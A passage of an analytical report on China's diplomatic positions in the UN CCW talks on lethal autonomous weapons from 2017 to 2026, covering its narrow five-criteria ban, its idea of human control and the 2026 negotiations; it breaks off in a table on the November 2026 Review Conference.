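# China in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2017 to 2026

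## How the Geneva talks work and what they have decided

China says it supports a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) once conditions are ripe, and it defines the weapons to be banned very narrowly. Diplomats use the term LAWS for weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action, though states dispute exactly what it covers. China's position matters because the country has a large military and advanced AI, and because states in the Geneva talks decide by consensus, so the talks cannot produce a treaty if China objects.

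### A convention with separate protocols

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or have indiscriminate effects. The convention itself contains only general rules, and the bans and restrictions on particular kinds of weapons are in separate protocols. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war.

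States join each protocol separately. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), 123 states then belonged to the convention but only 91 to the protocol on explosive remnants of war. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have agreed to be bound by it, and it binds only those that join. China could therefore allow the adoption of a protocol on LAWS without joining it.

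The parties adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995. It bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Other military lasers, such as range-finders, remain lawful, but armed forces must take all feasible precautions against blinding anyone with them. In 2016 the parties noted that there had been no confirmed use of a blinding laser weapon. *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022) explained that a ban on LAWS would take the same form.

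The drafters of 1995 could define their weapon by what it was designed to do, but the parties discussing LAWS could not agree which features matter. In 2019 India proposed the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, as a key characteristic, and Costa Rica and Peru found this too restrictive, according to *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a review by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

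### The consensus rule

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017, does most of the work. Despite its name, it is open to every party to the CCW, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend. The GGE can only make recommendations. The parties set its instructions, known as its mandate. They meet every year and normally hold a larger Review Conference every five years, which can open negotiations on a new protocol.

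At each of these levels, decisions are made without a vote and pass only if no party objects. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) records that in autumn 2025 the parties chose the chair of their annual meeting through a "written silence procedure", in which a proposal is circulated in writing and stands unless someone objects. Any one of the 128 parties can therefore block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) pointed out.

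A state can block a text by objecting in the GGE or, if the text gets through there, when the parties meet. In 2021 Russia and other opponents of a treaty kept the GGE from submitting a report on its proceedings, according to Klare. More often, states weaken a text by objecting to parts of it. Earlier GGE reports had included the phrase "human control", but in 2019 the United States insisted on removing it as a stand-alone phrase, and Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the final text omitted it. Wide support for a treaty does little to overcome objections. Midway through the November 2026 Review Conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published its tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the conference ended without a commitment to binding rules.

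States that want a treaty could pursue it in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. Supporters of a nuclear weapons ban used the Assembly to get their treaty, and Brazil, Chile and Mexico said in 2021 that they were open to such a route for LAWS. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* argues that many major military states want to keep the subject in the CCW because they can block anything there that goes against their interests. The argument for staying in the CCW is that if no state objects to a text, the states that build the weapons at least tolerate it, which would not be true of a treaty made without them.

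The consensus rule makes China's conduct harder to interpret. Once one delegation has objected, others that share the objection need not speak, so the adopted text alone does not show whether China would have accepted more.

### The decisions since 2016

Before the GGE existed, states discussed LAWS under the CCW in informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016.

| Date | Occasion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
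| December 2016 | Fifth Review Conference | Parties create the GGE and give it ten days of meetings in 2017 |
| 2017 | First GGE session | Experts begin work and agree a report by consensus |
| November 2019 | Annual meeting of the parties | Parties endorse eleven non-binding Guiding Principles |
| December 2021 | Sixth Review Conference | Parties extend the talks by ten days in 2022, with no mandate to negotiate a treaty |
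| November 2023 | Annual meeting of the parties | Parties ask the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument |
| 2024 to 2026 | Rolling text | The Chair turns states' proposals into successive drafts; no formal decision |
| 4 September 2026 | Last GGE session under the 2023 mandate | GGE adopts a report containing agreed elements |
| 16 to 21 November 2026 | Seventh Review Conference | Parties agree to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules |

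### The Guiding Principles

Until 2026, the eleven Guiding Principles were the main substantive agreement among the parties. The GGE drew up ten "possible" principles in 2018. A year later it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction. The parties endorsed the principles at a meeting in November 2019, but the Arms Control Association reported that they could not agree there to start a formal process towards a legal instrument.

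The first principle is that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS. IHL obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm. Under a related principle, states should consider whether the new technology could help them comply with IHL. That principle accommodates the argument Russia and the United States made in the 2019 sessions that autonomous weapons could apply force more precisely. Brazil, Chile and Pakistan were among the states that expected the opposite.

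Several principles concern human responsibility. Humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. The added principle allows humans and machines to interact in various ways at various stages of a weapon's life, as long as the weapon's use complies with the law. Another is that diplomats should not anthropomorphise the technology when they write policy.

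A third group covers the period before use. A state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. It should assess risks during design and testing, and consider hacking, proliferation and the risk of terrorists acquiring the weapon. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already required such legal reviews. Austria objected in 2019 that each state conducts these reviews at its own discretion, so they do not create an international standard.

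The remaining two principles are that measures under the CCW "should not hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses" of autonomous technology, and that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject because it seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

None of this defines LAWS, bans any of them or sets how much control a human must keep. The principles are also "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". States that considered existing law sufficient could accept them as easily as states that wanted a treaty, which is probably why all the states did.

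### The 2023 mandate and the report it produced

The disagreement over a treaty shows in the wording of the GGE's 2016, 2021 and 2023 mandates, none of which contains the verb "negotiate". In 2016 the parties asked the group to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that this wording was deliberately broad, because states still differed over what the problem was. The 2021 mandate was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In November 2023 the parties went further and told the GGE to "formulate", again by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", together with "other possible measures".

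The phrase "without prejudging its nature" in the 2023 mandate left open whether the result would be legally binding. An instrument can be a treaty or protocol, which binds the states that join it, or a political declaration or code of conduct, which is not legally binding. All of these were under discussion by 2019, when the chair of that year's talks listed the options in an addendum to the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). The list also included a compilation of existing law with good practices, better national weapons reviews, and no new legal measures. The 2023 mandate excluded none of these options, and it mentioned existing CCW protocols only as an "example" for the GGE to take into account.

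The word "elements" also left open whether the result would be legally binding. Elements are parts of a possible text, such as a paragraph on accountability or a description of the weapons concerned, and the GGE could agree on them without any promise that the parties would later combine them into a treaty. This let a delegation that wanted a ban and one that wanted a code of conduct work on the same paragraph without first settling what it was for. The drawback was that, at the end, the question of legal force went back to the parties unanswered.

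The mandate was firmer on procedure. The GGE had ten days of meetings a year, was to finish its work "preferably before the end of 2025", and had to report to the Seventh Review Conference. This was the group's first three-year mandate, as the Dutch ambassador in Geneva noted in the Government of the Netherlands' briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, and the group used all three years.

The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, organised the work around a rolling text, a single draft that he kept revising. He introduced it at the second session of 2024 as a synthesis of states' proposals. Reaching Critical Will's archive page, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, lists full versions dated 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025, and partial revisions made during the March and September 2025 sessions. Another version followed on 5 June 2026, and a month later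 it became the conclusions of the draft final report. In den Bosch opened the last session on 31 August, according to the United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch presented it the following week to the committee preparing the Review Conference, as recorded in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By his account, the agreed elements include a characterisation of LAWS (the talks' term for a working definition), affirm that IHL applies, require human judgement and control, and contain measures on risk and accountability. The report recommends that the parties endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the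 group should continue.

In den Bosch called this "a monumental result". Austria, which wants a treaty, told the same meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Both had a stake in how others saw the report. They agreed, however, that the parties could build on it. Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate.

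In November the Review Conference agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle the instrument's legal status (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The parties had set that question aside in 2023, and it now remains open until 2028.

### Who speaks for China, and which records exist

China speaks in the talks through the Foreign Ministry's Arms Control Department in Beijing and its ambassador for disarmament affairs in Geneva. Both are diplomatic offices, so their statements are good evidence of what China is willing to tell other states but much weaker evidence of what its armed forces are developing.

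The most reliable records are the working papers that China submits under its own name, because the UN publishes them as numbered documents in China's own wording. China submitted one, in Chinese and English, to the annual meeting of November 2025. That meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. A written paper was therefore the only way to set out a position there.

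The record of spoken statements is less complete. The secretariat posts a statement on the meeting's page only if the delegation sends it in. Under a 2016 decision, the CCW keeps formal summary records only for the final sessions of Review Conferences and annual meetings, not for the GGE. Chairs write summaries, but these mostly attribute views to "some delegations" or "many delegations". The United Nations summary for 2019 records that some states wanted a binding instrument, but not whether China was one of them.

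Campaigners fill part of this gap. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* archives statements by delegation, including China's, and the same organisation publishes reports on the sessions that record who said what. The reports are openly partisan. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, noted that the August session ran until 03:08 and called the resulting report disappointing. The organisation's reports are also hard to replace, and Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin cite them for several delegations' positions. They are more reliable on who spoke and what they proposed than on motives.

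The newest records are transcripts that the UN produces by automatic speech recognition, with a warning that they are not official. The United Nations transcript of September 2026 spells the Chair's surname in half a dozen ways and has China's delegate congratulating an "Ambassador Peru". Other errors affect the meaning, as when the Chair's list of agreed elements includes "a requirement of controlling human judgment". He almost certainly said "control and human judgement", since his next clause refers to "such control and human judgment". When a delegate speaks Chinese, an English transcript records the interpreter's words at best. The transcript of the session's opening on 31 August comes from a recording of 3 hours 24 minutes that the UN has since cut to 2 hours 56, so some passages may no longer match the audio. The transcripts show that China spoke and roughly what about, but a working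 paper or a posted statement is a better source for exact wording.

There is no public record of closed meetings. The delegations settled the final wording of November 2026 in a closed meeting, and the detailed account of that night comes from Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

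## Which weapons China would ban, and what it means by human control

China would ban an autonomous weapon only if it had five characteristics at once. China listed them in a position paper for the April 2018 GGE session and again in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which remains its fullest statement. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to that year's annual meeting, does not restate them. The UN's disarmament office lists five working papers for the 2026 sessions, none of them from China (UNODA, 2026).

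### The five criteria

In the 2022 wording, a weapon that China would ban has these characteristics:

1. Lethality, meaning "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in "the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination: "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation".
4. Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
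5. Evolution: the weapon learns by itself from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

China proposed a ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics", so a weapon with only four of them would not be banned. China also wrote that the characteristics were "not limited to" these five. If states added a sixth and again required all of them, the ban would cover even fewer weapons.

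China set no clear threshold for autonomy or evolution. It did not specify whether a weapon must exceed the expectations of the engineers who built it or of the soldiers who use it. It also did not explain when "executing a task" begins. If the task includes the launch, a person who launches the weapon has already intervened, and hardly any weapon would qualify. China encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria" for both characteristics but did not propose any.

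### From defining LAWS to defining a ban

Kania (2018) quoted the earlier list in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The later list had nearly the same wording, but "indiscriminate effect" was changed to "indiscriminate killing", and it referred to an "operation" that nobody could terminate instead of a "device".

The list's purpose changed more. In 2018 the five characteristics described LAWS as a whole, so a weapon that lacked any one of them did not count as LAWS. Kania pointed out that a highly autonomous weapon would fall outside the definition if it involved limited human participation and could tell legitimate targets from others. So would a weapon with a failsafe for shutting it down.

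In 2022 China used the same characteristics to describe only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and treated the definition of LAWS as a separate question. For that definition it suggested a much broader focus on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload". China was now willing to discuss rules for a drone with an off-switch, which its 2018 definition had excluded, though still not a ban.

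China based its argument for a narrow ban on the kill chain, the series of steps from observing a target to attacking it. It said a weapon can be autonomous at some of these steps without having indiscriminate effects, so a general ban might undermine legitimate defence and even peaceful uses of the technology. China gave the example of reconnaissance drones, which may be highly autonomous but raise no humanitarian concern if their autonomy plays no part in killing. It also warned that a broader discussion would produce more disagreement and make any outcome less likely.

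### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

The 2022 proposal is a version of what diplomats call the two-tier approach, in which states ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. China suggested a legal instrument on unacceptable weapons, modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers. Acceptable weapons could have a high degree of autonomy, but they would have to remain under human control at all times, with humans able to suspend them at any moment. Their use would also have to comply with international humanitarian law.

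China proposed that each country regulate acceptable weapons for itself. It asked states to show restraint in research and development, to train the people who develop and use the weapons, and to provide for "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life. It favoured "tiered and categorized regulation", but wrote that countries "should decide on their own specific measures" according to their national situation. Internationally, it proposed exchanges such as case studies and scenario workshops, and gave priority to ethical norms, but it did not propose treaty obligations for acceptable weapons.

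Some weapons would fall into neither class. One example is a weapon that nobody can stop after launch, but that attacks only tanks and does not learn. It lacks some of the five characteristics required to count as unacceptable, but it is not acceptable either, because humans cannot suspend it. China did not explain what rules would apply to such a weapon.

### Three illustrations

The three weapons below are hypothetical. Two are loitering munitions, drones that wait over an area before attacking. All three carry explosives, attack only armoured vehicles that their sensors recognise, and run software that does not change in flight. A single "no" would keep a weapon out of China's ban.

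| Illustration | Lethal | No human control throughout | No way to terminate | Indiscriminate | Evolves | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that its operator can recall | Yes | No | No | No | No | Acceptable, if its use complies with IHL |
| The same munition after its link is cut | Yes | Disputable | Yes | No | No | Neither |
| Swarm that picks its own targets under a human who can abort | Yes | No | No | No | No | Acceptable, if its use complies with IHL |

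The recallable munition falls outside the ban most clearly because its operator can end the attack. That reason no longer applies if the link is cut and the munition continues its mission instead of returning or destroying itself. Whether it then meets the autonomy criterion depends on when the task began, since the operator had control for part of the flight. Either way, the munition stays outside the ban because it still attacks only armoured vehicles and does not learn.

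This case is realistic. According to the UN transcript, Turkey told the GGE on 31 August 2026 that some systems must keep limited autonomy to complete their mission when an enemy disrupts communications.

The swarm chooses whom or what to attack, which is the decision that most concerns supporters of a treaty. Under China's criteria, this does not matter as long as a human can abort. Even if the swarm also learned in flight and fired at anything that moved, the abort command would keep it out of the ban, although IHL would forbid the attack. China's armed forces have shown interest in swarms. Kania reported that in April 2018 the air force announced a contest to evaluate fully autonomous ones.

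### The dispute over the cumulative test

In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, criticised the test. He argued that by requiring all five characteristics, China has drawn a "remarkably narrow line" that leaves out a wide range of emerging weapons, many of which China is developing. Those weapons could still fail to distinguish civilians from fighters, or misjudge proportionality in complex surroundings. Mako added that it is harder to establish who is accountable when a weapon has substantial but not full autonomy.

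The illustrations support Mako's point that the ban would cover very little. An army would also have little reason to want a weapon that meets all five criteria, because it might attack the army's own troops and nobody could call it off. Kania thought this especially true of China, whose military command prizes centralised control and hesitates to give even human subordinates much freedom. She also cited a 2011 Chinese military dictionary that defined an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. A weapon that does this successfully is not indiscriminate, so China's ban would not cover it.

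China's proposed ban would cover only weapons that kill regardless of their target, and international humanitarian law already forbids attacks of that kind. A treaty could make the prohibition explicit and extend it to development and production, but it would not outlaw any attack that is lawful today.

The best argument for a ban this narrow is that major powers might accept it. The blinding-laser protocol did not ban other military lasers, and a wide ban on autonomous weapons would do little good if the states that build them stayed out. A narrow ban would at least establish that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable. States would regulate the rest and could widen the ban later. Read literally, China's condition for acceptable weapons is fairly strict, since a munition that continued its attack after losing its link to its operator would not meet it.

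The promise of regulation is the weaker half of this reply, because each state would choose its own measures. In its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), China wrote that national weapons reviews could not resolve the concerns about LAWS because they differ from state to state and their evaluations have no binding legal force. The same objection applies to the national measures it proposed six years later.

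It is also unclear whether a narrow ban would attract the other major powers. In September 2026 Russia told the committee preparing the Review Conference that it saw no convincing argument for any new prohibitions or restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript.

### What China means by human control

China's working papers describe human control mainly as the power to stop a weapon. In 2022 China said that a weapon under human control is one that people can use in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner" and suspend at any time, in compliance with international humanitarian law. It did not require a person to choose or approve each target.

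The paper also calls for human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life cycle, including design, development and use, but does not specify what a human must do at each stage. Its only concrete requirement during an attack is that a human be able to suspend it. Mako compares this to supervision "on the loop", where a person watches the weapon and can intervene but need not approve every attack. How much the power to suspend an attack protects people depends on whether the supervisor understands what the weapon is about to do and has time to react, and China set no standard for either.

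Mako also wrote that China has maintained a clear position that LAWS must stay under "meaningful human control", a phrase that supporters of a treaty often use. China's papers do not support this. In 2016 China mentioned "meaningful human control" and "human judgement" only to call them vague concepts that could not replace a strict definition of the human role. The 2022 paper does not use the word "meaningful", and the 2025 paper does not discuss human control at all. Mako also quotes "appropriate" human involvement as China's wording, but the 2022 paper does not contain that wording either. Chinese delegates may have used both terms in speeches, but the papers support only the claim that acceptable weapons must always be "under human control".

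China had used the plainer phrase "human control" earlier. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that in a December 2021 position paper China called on countries to keep their weapon systems under human control. In its 2018 paper, as Kania quoted it, China also valued human-machine interaction because it helped prevent the indiscriminate killing that could follow a "breakaway from human control".

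The absence of "meaningful" matters in practice because supporters of a treaty use the word to rule out control that exists only on paper, such as that of an operator who has an abort button but does not know what the weapon has found. China's 2016 objection was reasonable to the extent that the word does not specify how much control is enough, but China did not supply the strict definition it had asked for. It has since accepted one of the terms it criticised, at least in a non-binding text. It joined the consensus on the GGE report of September 2026, which requires human judgement as well as control.

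### China's view of the Guiding Principles

There is little on record about what China thinks of the eleven Guiding Principles. China did not block the consensus when the parties endorsed them in 2019, but its working papers of 2022 and 2025 do not mention them. That omission does not mean China rejects the principles, and the papers do not show what Chinese delegates told the GGE about them between 2019 and 2021.

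Some of China's arguments overlap with the principles, most closely with the one on peaceful uses of autonomous technology. China warned in 2018 against premises that might impede the development of AI, and in 2022 against general bans that might restrict peaceful use. Its call for human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life also resembles the principle that the parties added in 2019. These similarities suggest which principles suit China best, but they are not evidence that China treats the set as a basis for a treaty.

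In 2022 China proposed a legal ban on one class of autonomous weapons. This suggests that it did not consider the principles sufficient for that class, since none of them bans a weapon. For all other autonomous weapons it proposed national measures and ethical norms, which are much closer to what the principles already contain.

### The characterisation agreed in September 2026

Paragraph 25 of the GGE's report characterises LAWS. Its central idea was already in the group's *Rolling text* (2025), on which members had reached provisional consensus by December 2025. The draft that a delegate read out on 31 August 2026 covered a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human" operating it. By 4 September the key phrase was "is capable of". According to the United Nations transcript of that day, the Chair put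 on record, hours before the adoption, that these words applied to everything that followed them in the paragraph.

This characterisation is far broader than the 2018 list, which also described LAWS as a whole. A weapon can now be a LAWS even if a human can switch it off, it attacks only lawful targets, or it never learns. Chile noted that the characterisation was not limited to systems that use artificial intelligence.

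Paragraph 25 is less directly comparable with the 2022 list of weapons to ban, because it does not prohibit anything. Pakistan stressed that the paragraph only sets the scope of the work and that the prohibitions and regulations belong elsewhere. China can therefore accept the paragraph's characterisation and still argue that states should prohibit only weapons with all five characteristics.

Even so, China tried to narrow the paragraph on 31 August. It supported the general structure, including a clause that excludes a weapon when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine its specific target or group of targets. But it wanted to delete the preceding sentence, under which a weapon remains a LAWS even though a human has designed or programmed it or determined a set of potential targets. China found this sentence vague and feared that it would count missiles and other existing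 weapons as LAWS.

Under the exclusion clause, the characterisation already left out a missile fired at a target its crew had chosen. The deletion would have mattered more for weapons sent against a type of target, such as any tank in a given area. Pakistan called the sentence "the heart" of the subparagraph. It was most worried about a munition that searches a wide area for a long time and selects its own targets within a category. Pakistan argued that the characterisation would cover very little if "group of targets" could mean such a category.

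China's other proposal was to specify that LAWS are designed to kill people and capable of doing so. Under the draft, a weapon could still be a LAWS if it damaged objects or injured people without killing them. Russia, the United States and India also wanted the opening sentence to mention lethality, but proposed different wording. China's version would have made the designer's intention part of the definition. Switzerland cautioned that this would shift attention from what a weapon can do to its stated purpose.

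In his statement of 4 September, the Chair went against China on both points. He said the characterisation "does not turn on the purpose for which a system was designed", and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals framed in that way. The sentence China wanted to delete remained. He explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the weapon selects which objects within it to attack, the weapon is still a LAWS. No delegation contested this reading before he suspended the meeting.

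On that reading, all three illustrations are LAWS, but China's ban would cover none of them. If the operator had instead directed the munition at a particular column of tanks, the exclusion clause would have applied. Brazil had objected that a munition might search for its assigned target for hours or days while conditions on the ground changed, so it wanted the exclusion to apply only if the operator also determined the time and circumstances of the attack. The Chair's statement dealt with who determines the target and did not mention time.

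China could have blocked the report over paragraph 25 but joined the consensus, and the following week it welcomed the report's adoption. It gave up little by accepting the paragraph, because the characterisation imposes no obligations and states can modify it later or exclude particular types of weapon under a further subparagraph.

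## China's support for a treaty "when conditions are ripe"

China has said since 2016 that it supports a legally binding instrument on LAWS. Over the following ten years, it narrowed what the instrument would ban and added a condition that countries must meet before negotiating one.

### The wording from 2016 to 2025

China's earliest offer to support a treaty was its least conditional. In its December 2016 position paper for the Fifth Review Conference, China supported developing "a legally binding protocol" on the use of LAWS, in a sentence that set no preconditions. It wanted the protocol to resemble the one on blinding lasers and to fill a gap in the law.

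On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation told the GGE that it wished to "negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Kania, who reported the statement, cited campaigners as saying the delegation had stressed that the ban was "limited to use only". States could still develop and produce the weapons under such a ban. The blinding-laser protocol does not ban development either, though it bans transfer as well as use.

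In December 2021, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on military AI in general at the Sixth Review Conference. According to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, Li said that rules were needed to stop AI from becoming a tool for war or hegemony. He also said that countries, "especially great powers, should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems". This was vaguer on LAWS than China's statements in 2016 and 2018, because each state would be restraining itself and "rules" could mean either a treaty or a code of conduct. China returned to a legal ban in its 2022 working paper, but only on the weapons it called unacceptable.

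By October 2024, China had made its support for a treaty conditional. In the *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), delivered in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, China said it was necessary to negotiate a legally binding instrument "when conditions are ripe" and looked forward to consensus on "definition, characterization and scope as soon as possible".

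A year later China told the same committee that it supported negotiating such an instrument "when the conditions are mature". It said in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) that states should first seek consensus on "the relevant working characterisations and the scope of the regulation".

"Ripe" and "mature" are probably two translations of the same Chinese expression. The other changes matter more. In 2025 China said explicitly that consensus should come before negotiations. It also seemed to relax its conditions, because it no longer mentioned a definition and asked only for "working" characterisations.

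In November 2025 China submitted a working paper to the annual meeting of the CCW parties, who can open negotiations under the convention. The paper did not mention a treaty on LAWS, although a month earlier China had declared its support for one in a committee that cannot open such negotiations. China supported the GGE in "continuing its discussions" and said that the Review Conference should "decide on the way forward". The omission may mean little, because the paper covered the whole convention and much of it concerned landmines.

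### The argument for waiting

China devotes only a few sentences to LAWS in each of these statements, but together they amount to an argument that states cannot write good rules until they agree on what they are regulating. China also holds that the rules will achieve little unless the main military powers accept them, and that this makes the CCW the right forum. In the meantime, in China's view, states should keep talking and regulate their own weapons.

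China has a practical reason to want the definition first. During the GGE's last session, it feared that a loose characterisation would count missiles and other existing weapons as LAWS. If negotiations began before the scope was settled, China would not know what it might be asked to give up.

Supporters of a treaty answer that states can settle the scope during negotiations. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the unfinished rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported that 76 states favoured moving to negotiations. Austria told the committee preparing the Review Conference that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve the issues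 the GGE had left open.

China's 2022 paper supports this answer, because China proposed a ban there without first settling the definition of LAWS. China's best reply is that delegations would bring the same dispute over scope into new negotiations, and any of them could still refuse the result.

China called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" in both 2024 and 2025 without giving a reason. India and Japan gave the usual reason in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, which is that the CCW includes the major military powers. But the consensus rule gives each of those powers a veto, so in practice the CCW can adopt only rules that the least willing of them will accept.

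Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed to Article 8 of the convention as a way around the veto. A state can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a protocol, and if a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Of the 76 states that Human Rights Watch counted, 70 were CCW parties. That would be enough if all of them backed this route, although a state can favour negotiations without wanting to start them over other states' objections. The majority could convene the conference but could not make China or Russia accept the result.

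Some supporters of a treaty share China's preference for the CCW. South Africa, which wanted a mandate to negotiate, warned the preparatory committee against moving the subject to another forum, because separate processes could deepen the divisions among states.

China could stay out of a protocol that other states adopted. Its insistence on consensus therefore makes more sense if it expects a protocol to put pressure even on states that do not join, for example by making certain weapons harder to defend in public.

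The idea of ripeness is the weakest part of the argument. China has set no date, and the only test it has named is consensus, which requires its own agreement. It could keep conditions unripe indefinitely by rejecting every characterisation of autonomous weapons broader than the one it prefers. Waiting is also risky if, as Human Rights Watch wrote, there are growing reports of autonomous weapons already in use on the battlefield, because until a treaty is agreed, only existing law and each state's own measures would restrain them.

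China's conduct in September 2026 is evidence against the suspicion that it only wants delay. After the Chair rejected its two main amendments to the characterisation, China still joined the consensus, when blocking it would have kept China's own condition for a treaty unmet.

### Whether the September 2026 agreement met the condition

The GGE's report gave China much of what it had asked for. In October 2025 China wanted consensus on "working characterisations", and eleven months later the group agreed on a characterisation of LAWS. This characterisation is provisional, but China had asked only for a working version. The United States told the preparatory committee that agreement on a characterisation had "long eluded us". Italy said that the characterisation was broad enough for states to refine it while negotiating an instrument.

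China also required consensus on "the scope of the regulation", and it is less clear whether states had reached it. They had agreed on roughly which weapons they were discussing, but not on which of them a new treaty should ban. France told the committee that the report confirmed the two-tier approach and contained clear prohibitions. But Russia, which had joined the consensus on the report, rejected any additional prohibitions or restrictions at the same meeting. Switzerland said that several significant questions about a future instrument still needed clarification.

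On a fair reading, the report met the part of the condition about characterisation but not the part about scope. China could cite either part in November, depending on whether it wanted negotiations.

In September, China told the preparatory committee that it supported the "continuous development of rules" for emerging technologies within the convention. It expected the Review Conference to reach, "through consensus-based negotiations", a "mutually acceptable mandate for next step work". The negotiations it referred to were about the mandate. China did not mention a treaty or say whether conditions were now ripe.

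Other delegations were more definite. Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama asked for negotiations, while Russia wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". France took a middle position, saying the mandate could be to negotiate but that France would work with everyone to find a text that could command consensus. China's wording is closest to that of South Korea, which hoped for a "mutually acceptable outcome" and did not ask for negotiations either.

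### The mandates of 2021 and 2023

China could have blocked either of the GGE's previous two mandates, but it accepted both. There is less evidence about whether it wanted more than they offered.

In December 2021, the parties declined to open negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists the speakers on the conference's opening day. Russia, India, Nigeria, the Philippines and two groups of states spoke when the conference took up the GGE's report. China did not, but it spoke later that day in the general exchange of views. The list does not cover the bargaining over the outcome document, where China would have had to support or oppose a mandate to negotiate.

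China supported the 2023 mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, at least after its adoption. In October 2024 it welcomed the group's "positive progress", and in November 2025 it backed further discussions in line with the mandate. It is unclear from these statements whether China had wanted the word "negotiate" in the 2023 mandate.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

There were two proposals for a protocol before the conference opened. The more ambitious one came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They proposed twenty-five days of negotiations over three sessions in 2027 and wanted a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Their mandate named no specific prohibitions but would have built on the elements agreed in September.

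Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on LAWS, circulated the other proposal on 23 October. It allowed two years, with fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Schialer and the conference's Swiss president-designate then began closed consultations with the delegations in Geneva.

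On 16 November, the opening day of the conference, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that both countries looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia delayed the start in a dispute over the rights of observers.

Løvold wrote that a clear majority backed the two-year proposal early in the week, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. But by Thursday evening, delegations had put all the proposal's operative parts in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed.

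| Time | Verb | What the talks would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
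| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
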